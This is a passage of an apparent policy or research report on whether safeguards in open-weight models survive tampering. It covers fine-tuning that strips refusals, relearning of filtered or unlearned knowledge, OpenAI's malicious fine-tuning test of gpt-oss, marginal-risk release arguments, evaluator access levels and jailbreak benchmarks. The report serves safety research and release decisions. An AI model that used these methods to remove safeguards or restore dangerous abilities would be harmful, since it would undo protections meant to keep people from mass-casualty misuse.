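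These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants on each request and counted a success if any worked. But ten variants, chosen in advance using separate requests, achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR provided some protection, since the same attack succeeded 85% of the time against the model without either defense. A developer could claim that TAR makes this attack less reliable, but not that the model's refusals are permanent.

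### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal defenses leave the model's dangerous knowledge in place and are meant to block access to it. In *data filtering*, the developer flags documents on a dangerous subject and removes them before training, so the model never learns from them. The training objective doesn't change.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this approach for open-weight models. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A keyword list first picked out documents that might be about biological threats. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked these documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. A stricter version discarded every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training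 and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

The version of the filter with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But the stricter filter threw away many harmless documents, and standard tests may not show everything the model lost. A developer also has to decide what to filter before training begins, and fixing a badly designed filter may mean training the model again.

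O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Filtering also held up under fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the later safeguards. This supports the claim that honest users who adapt a filtered model are unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by mistake.

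Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it receives in a prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if an attacker can find the right passage, the model may not add much. But experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting such material, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether knowledgeable models have the same advantage.

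Filtering also seems to work for specialized facts but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude from almost any text, but can learn precise scientific facts only from a small set of documents. Whether filtering works for facts still depends on the details. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it did not work in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

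### Follow-up studies of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Token-level filtering also slightly reduced the models' ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

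The 7,000-fold figure measures how much medical ability the model lost, not how much work an attacker needs to restore it, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the original training. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models on medical text. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the one with token filtering needed 13 times as much text as one whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training. The one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to the size of their original training, which is worrying for developers of frontier models.

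*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. The combination made the subject harder to restore in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but with every method, including this one, the model eventually matched the unfiltered model within the tested budget.

Developers have less reason to be confident in data filtering for models of biological sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), further training restored a filtered 3-billion-parameter model's predictions about viral proteins almost exactly to the level of an unfiltered model's. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found signs that Evo 2, a biology model trained on filtered data, still held information about virulence in its internal activations. Predictions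 from these activations were 77% better than predictions from a general language model's activations, which is a fairly low bar because general language models aren't designed to read genetic sequences.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained the same filtered and unfiltered models on biology questions for 293 steps. In some runs, they first applied a preparatory step that takes little compute and changes how fast a model learns but not its answers. The table shows average accuracy after training.

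| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, prepared to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, prepared to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The preparatory step erased the filtered model's advantage on the questions used in training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, which goes further than their results support. On new questions, which better test what the model has learned, the filtered model was still 6 points behind, though with only three runs of each kind, that gap could be due to chance. Their attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used questions instead of scientific text.

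The last row is more damaging because the unfiltered model, which had lost no knowledge, now seemed more resistant than the filtered one. A developer could therefore publish a model that looks tamper-resistant in a standard test even though an attacker could easily reverse the effect.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model's lack of information about a task doesn't by itself guarantee that it will learn the task slowly. Suppose a model's output is aX, where X is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is X. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. With a loss of ½(a − 1)², one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the output is then always correct. Real models are far more complicated, but the example rules out any general guarantee of slow learning based only on the information a model contains at release. The researchers still consider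 filtering useful.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering is no help to a developer that has already trained its model. *Unlearning* methods try to remove the knowledge afterwards, usually by minimizing a sum of two losses:

> L = L_suppress + λL_retain

In the unlearning objective, L_suppress is low when the model does badly on the unwanted subject, and L_retain is low when it still does well on everything else. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that attackers can often undo this unlearning because the objective changes the model's outputs at release, but not how readily the model would learn the subject from new examples.

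The method adds a third loss. It briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the unwanted subject to see which internal units respond most, then pushes those units in the real model into a range where training barely changes them. The defended models kept at least 95% of their ordinary performance.

In tests on Zephyr-7B, the attack lasted 150 steps. Toward the end, the defended model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio and the undefended one 65.4%, with 25% expected from guessing. But an older unlearning method scored 34.8% in the same test, so the new loss added little here.

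The method did worse on the largest model in another experiment, which tested whether it could stop models from learning facts about fictional authors. When the attacker's examples differed from the ones used to build the defense, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 92.9% on a measure of how much it had learned, compared with 90.9% without the defense. The defense roughly halved the score only when the attacker used exactly the same examples, which a developer can't count on.

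### What "resists N steps" means

A number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's budget, because each step can include more or fewer examples.

| Defense | Steps | Examples per step | Total, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the added loss, on Zephyr-7B | 150 | 16 | 2,400 |
| Six refusal defenses | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| Document filtering | About 10,000 | 16 | About 150,000 |

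Even these totals aren't fully comparable, since the examples differ in length and quality. A developer that claims resistance should also state the data, the kinds of attack, how many configurations the testers tried and how much of its ordinary ability the model kept after the attack.

An attack that succeeds after spending $500 shows that removing the safeguard costs at most $500, but if it fails, a different attack might still work for $50. Results from Kuo and colleagues and from Rosati and colleagues show that this is a practical concern. A claim to resist 10,000 steps therefore covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

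### When a higher cost supports a release

Researchers who build these defenses mostly accept that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. They argue that making an attack harder is still useful because it stops people who lack the money, skill or patience.

The need for computing power does little to stop these attackers. Each of the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of an attack can almost certainly run more. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

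Data may be a stronger barrier. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training material. This would favor filtering over refusal defenses, because an attacker who only wants to remove refusals doesn't have to teach the model any science. But the argument is still a conjecture, because the researchers used a ready-made dataset in their own attacks, and they say little is known about how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its effect.

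The cost also has to be compared with the attacker's alternatives. Let C be the cheapest way to restore dangerous help in the released model, B the largest budget of anyone who would do so and share the result, and C_alt the cost of getting equally good help elsewhere. The release adds little risk of misuse if:

> C > B or C ≥ C_alt

If C is greater than B, nobody who would share a restored model can afford to make one. If C is at least C_alt, attackers gain nothing by choosing this model. The second condition is often easier to support because a developer can test competing open models directly. It holds easily if an equally capable unprotected model is already available, but then the defense adds little to the argument for release.

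The first condition is much harder to establish, because the published tests provide no reliable lower limit on C. A developer could reasonably rely on the condition when the possible harm is moderate, or as an extra margin when the model would be only slightly dangerous without its protections. It would be a poor basis for releasing a model that could give novices substantial new help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, because the developer could not take the model back if the estimate of C were wrong.

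## Testing a deliberately modified model before releasing its weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a *malicious fine-tuning test*, in which it trains the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would, and measures the result. This is the best evidence available for a capability claim about attackers with weight access. It supports a release well if the modified model stays far below a danger threshold. The support is weaker if the test shows only that the modified model is about as dangerous as other open models, because every release makes that easier for the next developer to show.

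### How the test works

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Wallace and colleagues, who did the work at OpenAI, proposed malicious fine-tuning as a more direct measure. The developer goes through six steps:

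1. Choose a type of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and decide how much skill, data and money the attacker has.
2. Train the model to stop refusing requests.
3. Train it further on tasks from the chosen field, to make it as capable there as possible.
4. Give it tools that an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands.
5. Measure it on tasks that stand in for the hard parts of causing harm.
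6. Compare its scores with a danger threshold and with the scores of existing models.

Developers compare the modified model with existing ones to estimate *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available:

> marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A very dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so developers compare test scores and argue that a model scoring no higher than competing models adds little risk.

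### How OpenAI modified gpt-oss

OpenAI published the first detailed test of this kind in August 2025, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that month. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task), the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

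OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's training system for its reasoning models. They covered biology and cybersecurity. They left out another risk OpenAI tracks, that models will improve themselves, because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning about problems from public datasets, internal datasets and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

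For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They gave the model a terminal and a browser but blocked websites that contained solutions. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### Biology results

OpenAI used its "High" capability level as the danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The main reference point was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which gave an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a task into smaller requests. They also tested three open-weight models,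 DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
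| Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 PhD scientists | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the test with long answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the experts. The modified version did much worse at debugging protocols, where it still scored below the experts even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

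SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a little to the biological capabilities available from open models, but doesn't significantly advance them. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the models they compared it with. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

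### Cybersecurity results

Training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On the professional challenges, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. The researchers also tested the models in five simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of steps. Every model scored 0% without hints.

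Removing refusals and browser training had both helped in biology, but neither helped in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues then tried other methods, including training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Attackers could also keep retrying, but the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not for one trying to stay hidden on a live network.

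Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues were therefore not surprised that extra training on hacking did so little, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

The study compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity. It therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss was below the threshold for cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could do.

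### Outside feedback and the decision to release

Wallace and colleagues thank SecureBio, the AI evaluation organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback on the work. Such feedback can expose weak tests or missing comparisons, but it is a weaker check than having an outside team try to make the model dangerous. OpenAI did all the training itself.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. The company then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to that decision, and that the full determination also involves threat models and available safeguards.

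### How far open models have moved since

The gpt-oss scores are out of date. The two open models that AISI tested in July 2026 were only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, and those closed models were all newer than o3. So a developer whose new model compares well with the best open models can no longer assume it is below o3 in cybersecurity.

Open models are now much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss handled badly. Thinking Machines Lab recently gave several models ten hours to speed up programs for graphics processors. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 60.5 of 69 tasks on average, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5.

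Smaller open models have improved quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares that model with Inkling-Small, released a little over three months earlier. The newer model scored 31 on the firm's index of general ability, up from 13, and 46% on a test of automated office-style work, up from 5%. Part of the gain comes from using more computing power, since the newer model has about twice as many parameters and writes about four times as much text per task.

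None of these benchmarks measures dangerous abilities. But gpt-oss failed at hacking in large part because it lacked general skill as an agent, so an attacker who fine-tuned a current open model would start with a much better agent. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. On July 31, it explained how it had assessed them. The lab credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of fine-tuning test, but it asked a narrower question. Because neither model was among the most capable available, it mainly tested whether publishing them would add material risk to what existing open models already posed.

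The company's internal tests covered knowledge and practical use of dangerous science and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages using text, images and sound. In each area, the company found the two models similar to other open-weight models.

Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the four, only FAR.AI's work directly concerns the kinds of harm in OpenAI's study.

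Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the Inkling models' worst-case capabilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions tests of versions with suppressed refusals. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines left the fine-tuning study's scores, training budget, data and tools out of its July account and both model cards. Readers can see that the company did the right kind of test, but they can't judge how hard it tried or how close the result was. OpenAI's account also leaves out details that might help attackers, but it includes the assumed budget, the reference models and the results for each test.

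The general benchmarks in the Inkling card make the company's conclusion plausible, because GLM 5.2, an open model that was already available, did better on several of them.

| Benchmark | Inkling | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic questions, text only | 29.7% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Fixing problems in real software | 54.3% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Completing tasks in a terminal | 63.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

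An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would probably have chosen GLM 5.2, but this is indirect evidence about the risk of releasing Inkling. Inkling accepts sound as well as text and images, and its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, designed it to be easy to customize. The lab recognized that such features could make harmful abilities easier to use, and that finding no advance in dangerous capabilities is "not sufficient" by itself.

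### Whether Inkling 2 had the same test

Thinking Machines Lab planned outside tests of Inkling 2 Small before publishing its weights. Outside red teams can test a model without training it to be more dangerous, so the planned tests don't show whether the company repeated the fine-tuning study.

The July result can't be applied to Inkling 2 Small, a different and much more capable model, so a new study would be worthwhile. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were public. Models from China also count when assessing marginal risk, because anyone can download them. On every benchmark in the company's own comparison of coding and research skills, at least one of four rivals beat Inkling 2 Small. The marginal-risk argument may therefore still hold, but it needs evidence about dangerous abilities.

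The company has also kept releasing models. On November 20, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced a version with about 26 billion parameters, small enough to run on users' own equipment. It is probably less capable of dangerous tasks than the larger models, but far more people can run and modify it.

### The argument for release

The argument that developers draw from these tests has three premises:

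1. The test comes close to the worst that a realistic attacker could do with the weights.
2. The modified model stays below a danger threshold, or it adds little to what attackers can already get.
3. A model that meets one of those conditions is acceptable to release.

If all three are true, the developer may publish the weights. OpenAI applied both conditions to biology but only the threshold to cybersecurity. For weapons and cyberattacks, Thinking Machines relied on the claim that Inkling added little.

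### Whether the test matches the worst attacker

Suppose the modified model reaches a score of *s*, the best score any attacker could reach is *s\**, and the danger threshold is *T*. The test shows that *s\** is at least *s*. The developer needs to know that *s\** is less than *T*, so it has to argue that no attacker could beat the modified model's score by *T* − *s* or more.

OpenAI had good reason to think that few attackers could train the model more skillfully, because its researchers knew gpt-oss well and had one of the best training systems in the world. Trying several methods also gave them some idea of how much they might have missed. For example, if no alternative adds more than four points, a margin of 20 points looks comfortable but one of five doesn't.

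The training data was a weaker point. Wallace and colleagues describe it as small and incomplete. The cyber set, for example, had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. When training on such data produces no improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the data may not have been good enough to teach it more. Trying other methods with much the same data can't fully settle which explanation is right. A government with its own collection of attacks might do better with the same computing budget.

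A richer attacker could also train the model on much more scientific text. OpenAI had cut some biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's original training by about half, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring filtered documents might help an attacker. However, they report that o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction, did no better than gpt-oss on biology after the same training to stop refusing. Restoring the missing data might therefore gain an attacker little. But the two models differ in other ways too, and gpt-oss's biology data was reduced rather than removed.

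Later improvements in tools are a more serious problem. Most of the modified model's gains in biology in 2025 came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so better tools could improve its performance later, even with the same weights. The researchers used simple tools and didn't try systems in which several agents share the work, or ones that combine gpt-oss with other models. Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments showed that answers from newer closed models can also improve an older open one.

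The skill needed for the attack is also becoming easier to get. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can carry out the later stages of training another model. Thinking Machines Lab reports scores of 31.9% for Inkling 2 Small and 36.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's worst-case estimate, which already assumed an expert attacker, but it suggests that more people will be able to come close to that worst case.

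One reply is that an attacker with better tools would use them with a better model. Few people planning an attack today would choose gpt-oss over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a good reason not to worry much about gpt-oss now. However, this argument depends on newer open models being more dangerous, so it passes the problem to their developers. It would also fail for a model that remained the best open one in a specialized field for years.

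### Whether the threshold is in the right place

OpenAI's High level is a written description of help for novices and has no matching benchmark score, so Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3 instead. If o3 is below High and the modified gpt-oss is no better than o3, then the modified gpt-oss should be below High too. This inference depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly and on the tests measuring the abilities that matter.

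The modified gpt-oss was only narrowly below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss. The margin was wider in cybersecurity, where no model could get through even an easy simulated network without hints.

The tests may also overstate the danger. Most use harmless questions about the difficult steps, and a model that answers them well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. The modified model's trouble with debugging protocols supports this. But harmless questions can miss a step where the model would help a lot, so a developer shouldn't treat scores on these questions as an upper limit on the danger.

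### A baseline that rises with every release

Even if every developer tests honestly and adds only a little, their releases can add up to a large increase. Suppose that each developer may publish a model whose worst-case score is at most *m* points above the best open model. If the best open model starts at *b₀*, then after *n* releases the best score can be as high as:

> bₙ = b₀ + nm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger threshold is 60, the best open model scores 40, and each release may beat the best open model by *m* = 3 points. The seventh release could then score 61, which is past the threshold, even though all seven developers could truthfully report that they had added little. The eighth developer would have an even easier argument, because it could point to an open model that was already dangerous.

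Measurement error can cause the same drift unintentionally. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points. If developers release models because they score "within noise" of their rivals, each release may add a few points. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on more questions, or by comparing the model with the best open model from a fixed date as well as the latest one.

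Open models can also help developers build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Releasing Kimi K2.5 therefore helped another company build an open model, an effect that a comparison of scores on release day doesn't measure.

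A comparison of scores can also leave out the cost of hardware. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling-Small 40 points on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index and Inkling 41. The compressed version of Inkling needs four high-end NVIDIA processors, while the compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on one. Inkling-Small therefore added nothing by score, but it made roughly the same general ability available to people with a quarter of the hardware, which is one way a release can increase risk.

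Defenders of the marginal argument can answer that if an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one deprives honest users of some benefit and prevents almost no harm. This is right when the existing model really is as capable, cheap and easy to modify as the new one. The argument is less convincing when the new model is slightly better in each respect, as is usually the case with models developers want to release.

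Another answer is that society's defenses improve too. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today may become less risky to release later, and it favors giving defenders early access so that they can fix vulnerable systems before the weights are public. This could work for cybersecurity, since attackers gain less from a model that finds flaws if defenders have already used it to fix them. A few months of early access seems less likely to protect people from a biological weapon.

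Wallace and colleagues recognized the problem of a rising baseline and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. That amounts to changing "or" to "and" in the second premise, so that a model has to stay below the threshold and also add little risk. In the example, the seventh developer would have to stop at 60. The drawback is that once somebody else has crossed the threshold, careful developers would have to withhold models that add almost no risk. This seems justified for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, where even a small increase in the number of capable attackers matters. For less severe harms, a low marginal risk may be enough to justify release.

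### From a test result to a decision

Even if the first two premises hold, the third requires a judgment about benefits and acceptable error. Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights let more people shape and inspect AI and keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies. Those benefits could justify a small risk. The size of that risk depends on how confident the developer is in its test. A developer that is 95% sure its model is below the threshold still accepts a 1-in-20 chance that it has permanently published a dangerous one.

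Developers have not yet said what level of confidence they require. Thinking Machines Lab calls its July framework incomplete and says it has not settled what evidence should justify wider access, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what should make the company stop. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until then, outsiders can check whether the company ran a test, but not whether any result would have led it to keep the weights private.

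## How papers and outside evaluators state which attacker they tested

An outside evaluator can support a safety claim only if it has at least as much access to the model as the attacker in the claim. In several 2026 evaluations of open-weight models, testers could only prompt the models, although anyone could download and alter them. The results are useful mostly for claims about people who use a hosted copy.

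### Why the evaluator needs the attacker's access

This requirement follows from the carry-down rule. The claim is again that H(A, B), the worst the attacker can do, stays below T. Suppose an evaluator with operations A_E and budget B_E measures a score of *s*. If it has less access than the attacker, and no larger a budget, then:

> s ≤ H(A_E, B_E) ≤ H(A, B)

A score of T or more therefore refutes the claim, but a lower score does not settle it, because the attacker's extra operations might raise H.

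If the evaluator has more access than the attacker and at least as large a budget, then H(A, B) ≤ H(A_E, B_E). A low score now supports the claim, as long as the evaluator came close to the worst it could do. A high score might depend on something the attacker can't do.

| Evaluator's access | Score below T | Score of T or more |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the attacker's | Leaves the claim open | Refutes the claim |
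| The same as the attacker's | Supports the claim | Refutes the claim |
| More than the attacker's | Supports the claim | Leaves the claim open |

An evaluator who only sends prompts can show that an open-weight model is unsafe to publish, but not that it is safe.

Some evaluators already recommend part of this rule. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has a standard for outside evaluations, advises developers to let evaluators fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

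### What deeper access allows and what it risks

Charnock and colleagues classify the access that companies could give to outside evaluators. They look separately at access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels describe evaluators' access, but they correspond roughly to the attackers in this report.

| Evaluator level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Closest attacker |
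|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, including to a version without refusals, and switch filters off | Prompt access |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on any data, and see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Fine-tuning access |
| AL3 | Also read and change internal activations, and choose what the training rewards | Weight access |

An AL1 evaluator can do more than an ordinary customer. Testing a version without refusals gives a rough idea of what a thief could get by removing the refusals from stolen weights, but not of what the thief could add by training the model further.

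Evaluators have limited time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who downloads a model can work on it for years. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since token probabilities allow a more precise estimate from fewer samples. But some flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outputs alone, however long the evaluator has.

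As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 access on a closed model. Companies hesitate to grant it partly because a leak could reveal how to get past their filters, and a dishonest evaluator could use the model version without refusals to plan an attack.

In a Google-supported project, the British defense and security think tank RUSI asked experts to rate such risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the resulting matrix, which compares types of evaluator access with types of security risk. The table shows part of the matrix.

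| Evaluator's access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are indicative expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues expect others to revise them. They consider the ability to change a model, which includes fine-tuning, the riskiest kind of access. Evaluators therefore need one of the riskier kinds of access to check a claim about customers who can fine-tune. Hurel and colleagues suggest isolating the fine-tuning from other systems and making credentials expire automatically. A developer could then allow the test without handing over a copy of the weights.

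The matrix covers only closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, theft is no longer a reason to restrict evaluators, because anyone can already get the weights. An evaluator may still test only with prompts, since fine-tuning a large model takes money and skill, but the resulting safety claim then covers only attackers who use prompts.

European regulators may get deeper access to models. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules specify that this access includes the weights, the hosting infrastructure and any access the company gives its own employees. The institute supports the change, arguing that API tests miss some systemic risks. With the weights, officials could check what someone who stole a closed model might do with it.

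### One label for different attackers

Most papers on attacks describe access as black-box, gray-box or white-box, but they use the last two terms inconsistently. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a white-box attacker reads the weights to calculate better prompts. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a white-box attacker can also change any parameter, fine-tune the model and run it locally. A defense that works against the first attacker may therefore not work against the second.

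Papers use "gray-box" for different kinds of access. It can mean that the attacker sees token probabilities, as in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, or knows the system prompt, as in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as gray-box access too. A paper should therefore list what the attacker can do instead of relying on the label.

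A paper can describe its attacker well and still draw too broad a conclusion. The paper on pre-model safeguards concludes that guards placed before and after a model can reduce jailbreaks by both black-box and white-box attackers. This is plausible for a white-box attacker who studies a downloaded copy and then attacks a hosted service. But the paper also allows this attacker to run the model locally, without the guards.

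No one seems to have published a count of how many papers leave out the attacker's access. Shahriar and colleagues come closest. Of the 77 papers on threats to AI agents that they report as stating it, 51.9% assume black-box access, 27.3% no access to the model at all, 15.6% white-box and 5.2% gray-box. Because these shares cover only papers that state the access, they can't show how many leave it out. Another review, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), can't show this either, because it included only studies that describe their attacker in enough detail.

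Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found a related omission in 23 of them (30.3%), which do not define harm. Another 18 rely on the judging model's classification of what is harmful. The review covers papers that call their work red teaming, so the share may differ in other jailbreak research.

The missing definitions can change results. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges, which put the success rate of one attack from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the target model. One judge rated Llama-3 less robust than Llama-2, and another's results suggested the opposite. One source of error was a filter that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. If a paper doesn't say how it judged harm, readers can't tell what H measures, even if they know exactly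 what the attacker could do.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 with an unusually clear statement of scope. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, assume an attacker who sends one text prompt through the public interface and sees the reply. They list what they did not test:

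- conversations of several turns
- images and other non-text inputs
- agents that use tools
- extraction of the system prompt
- attacks on training, including poisoned data
- changes to the weights
- attacks that need the model's internal states

The researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 3.65% (7 of 192 replies) to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm.

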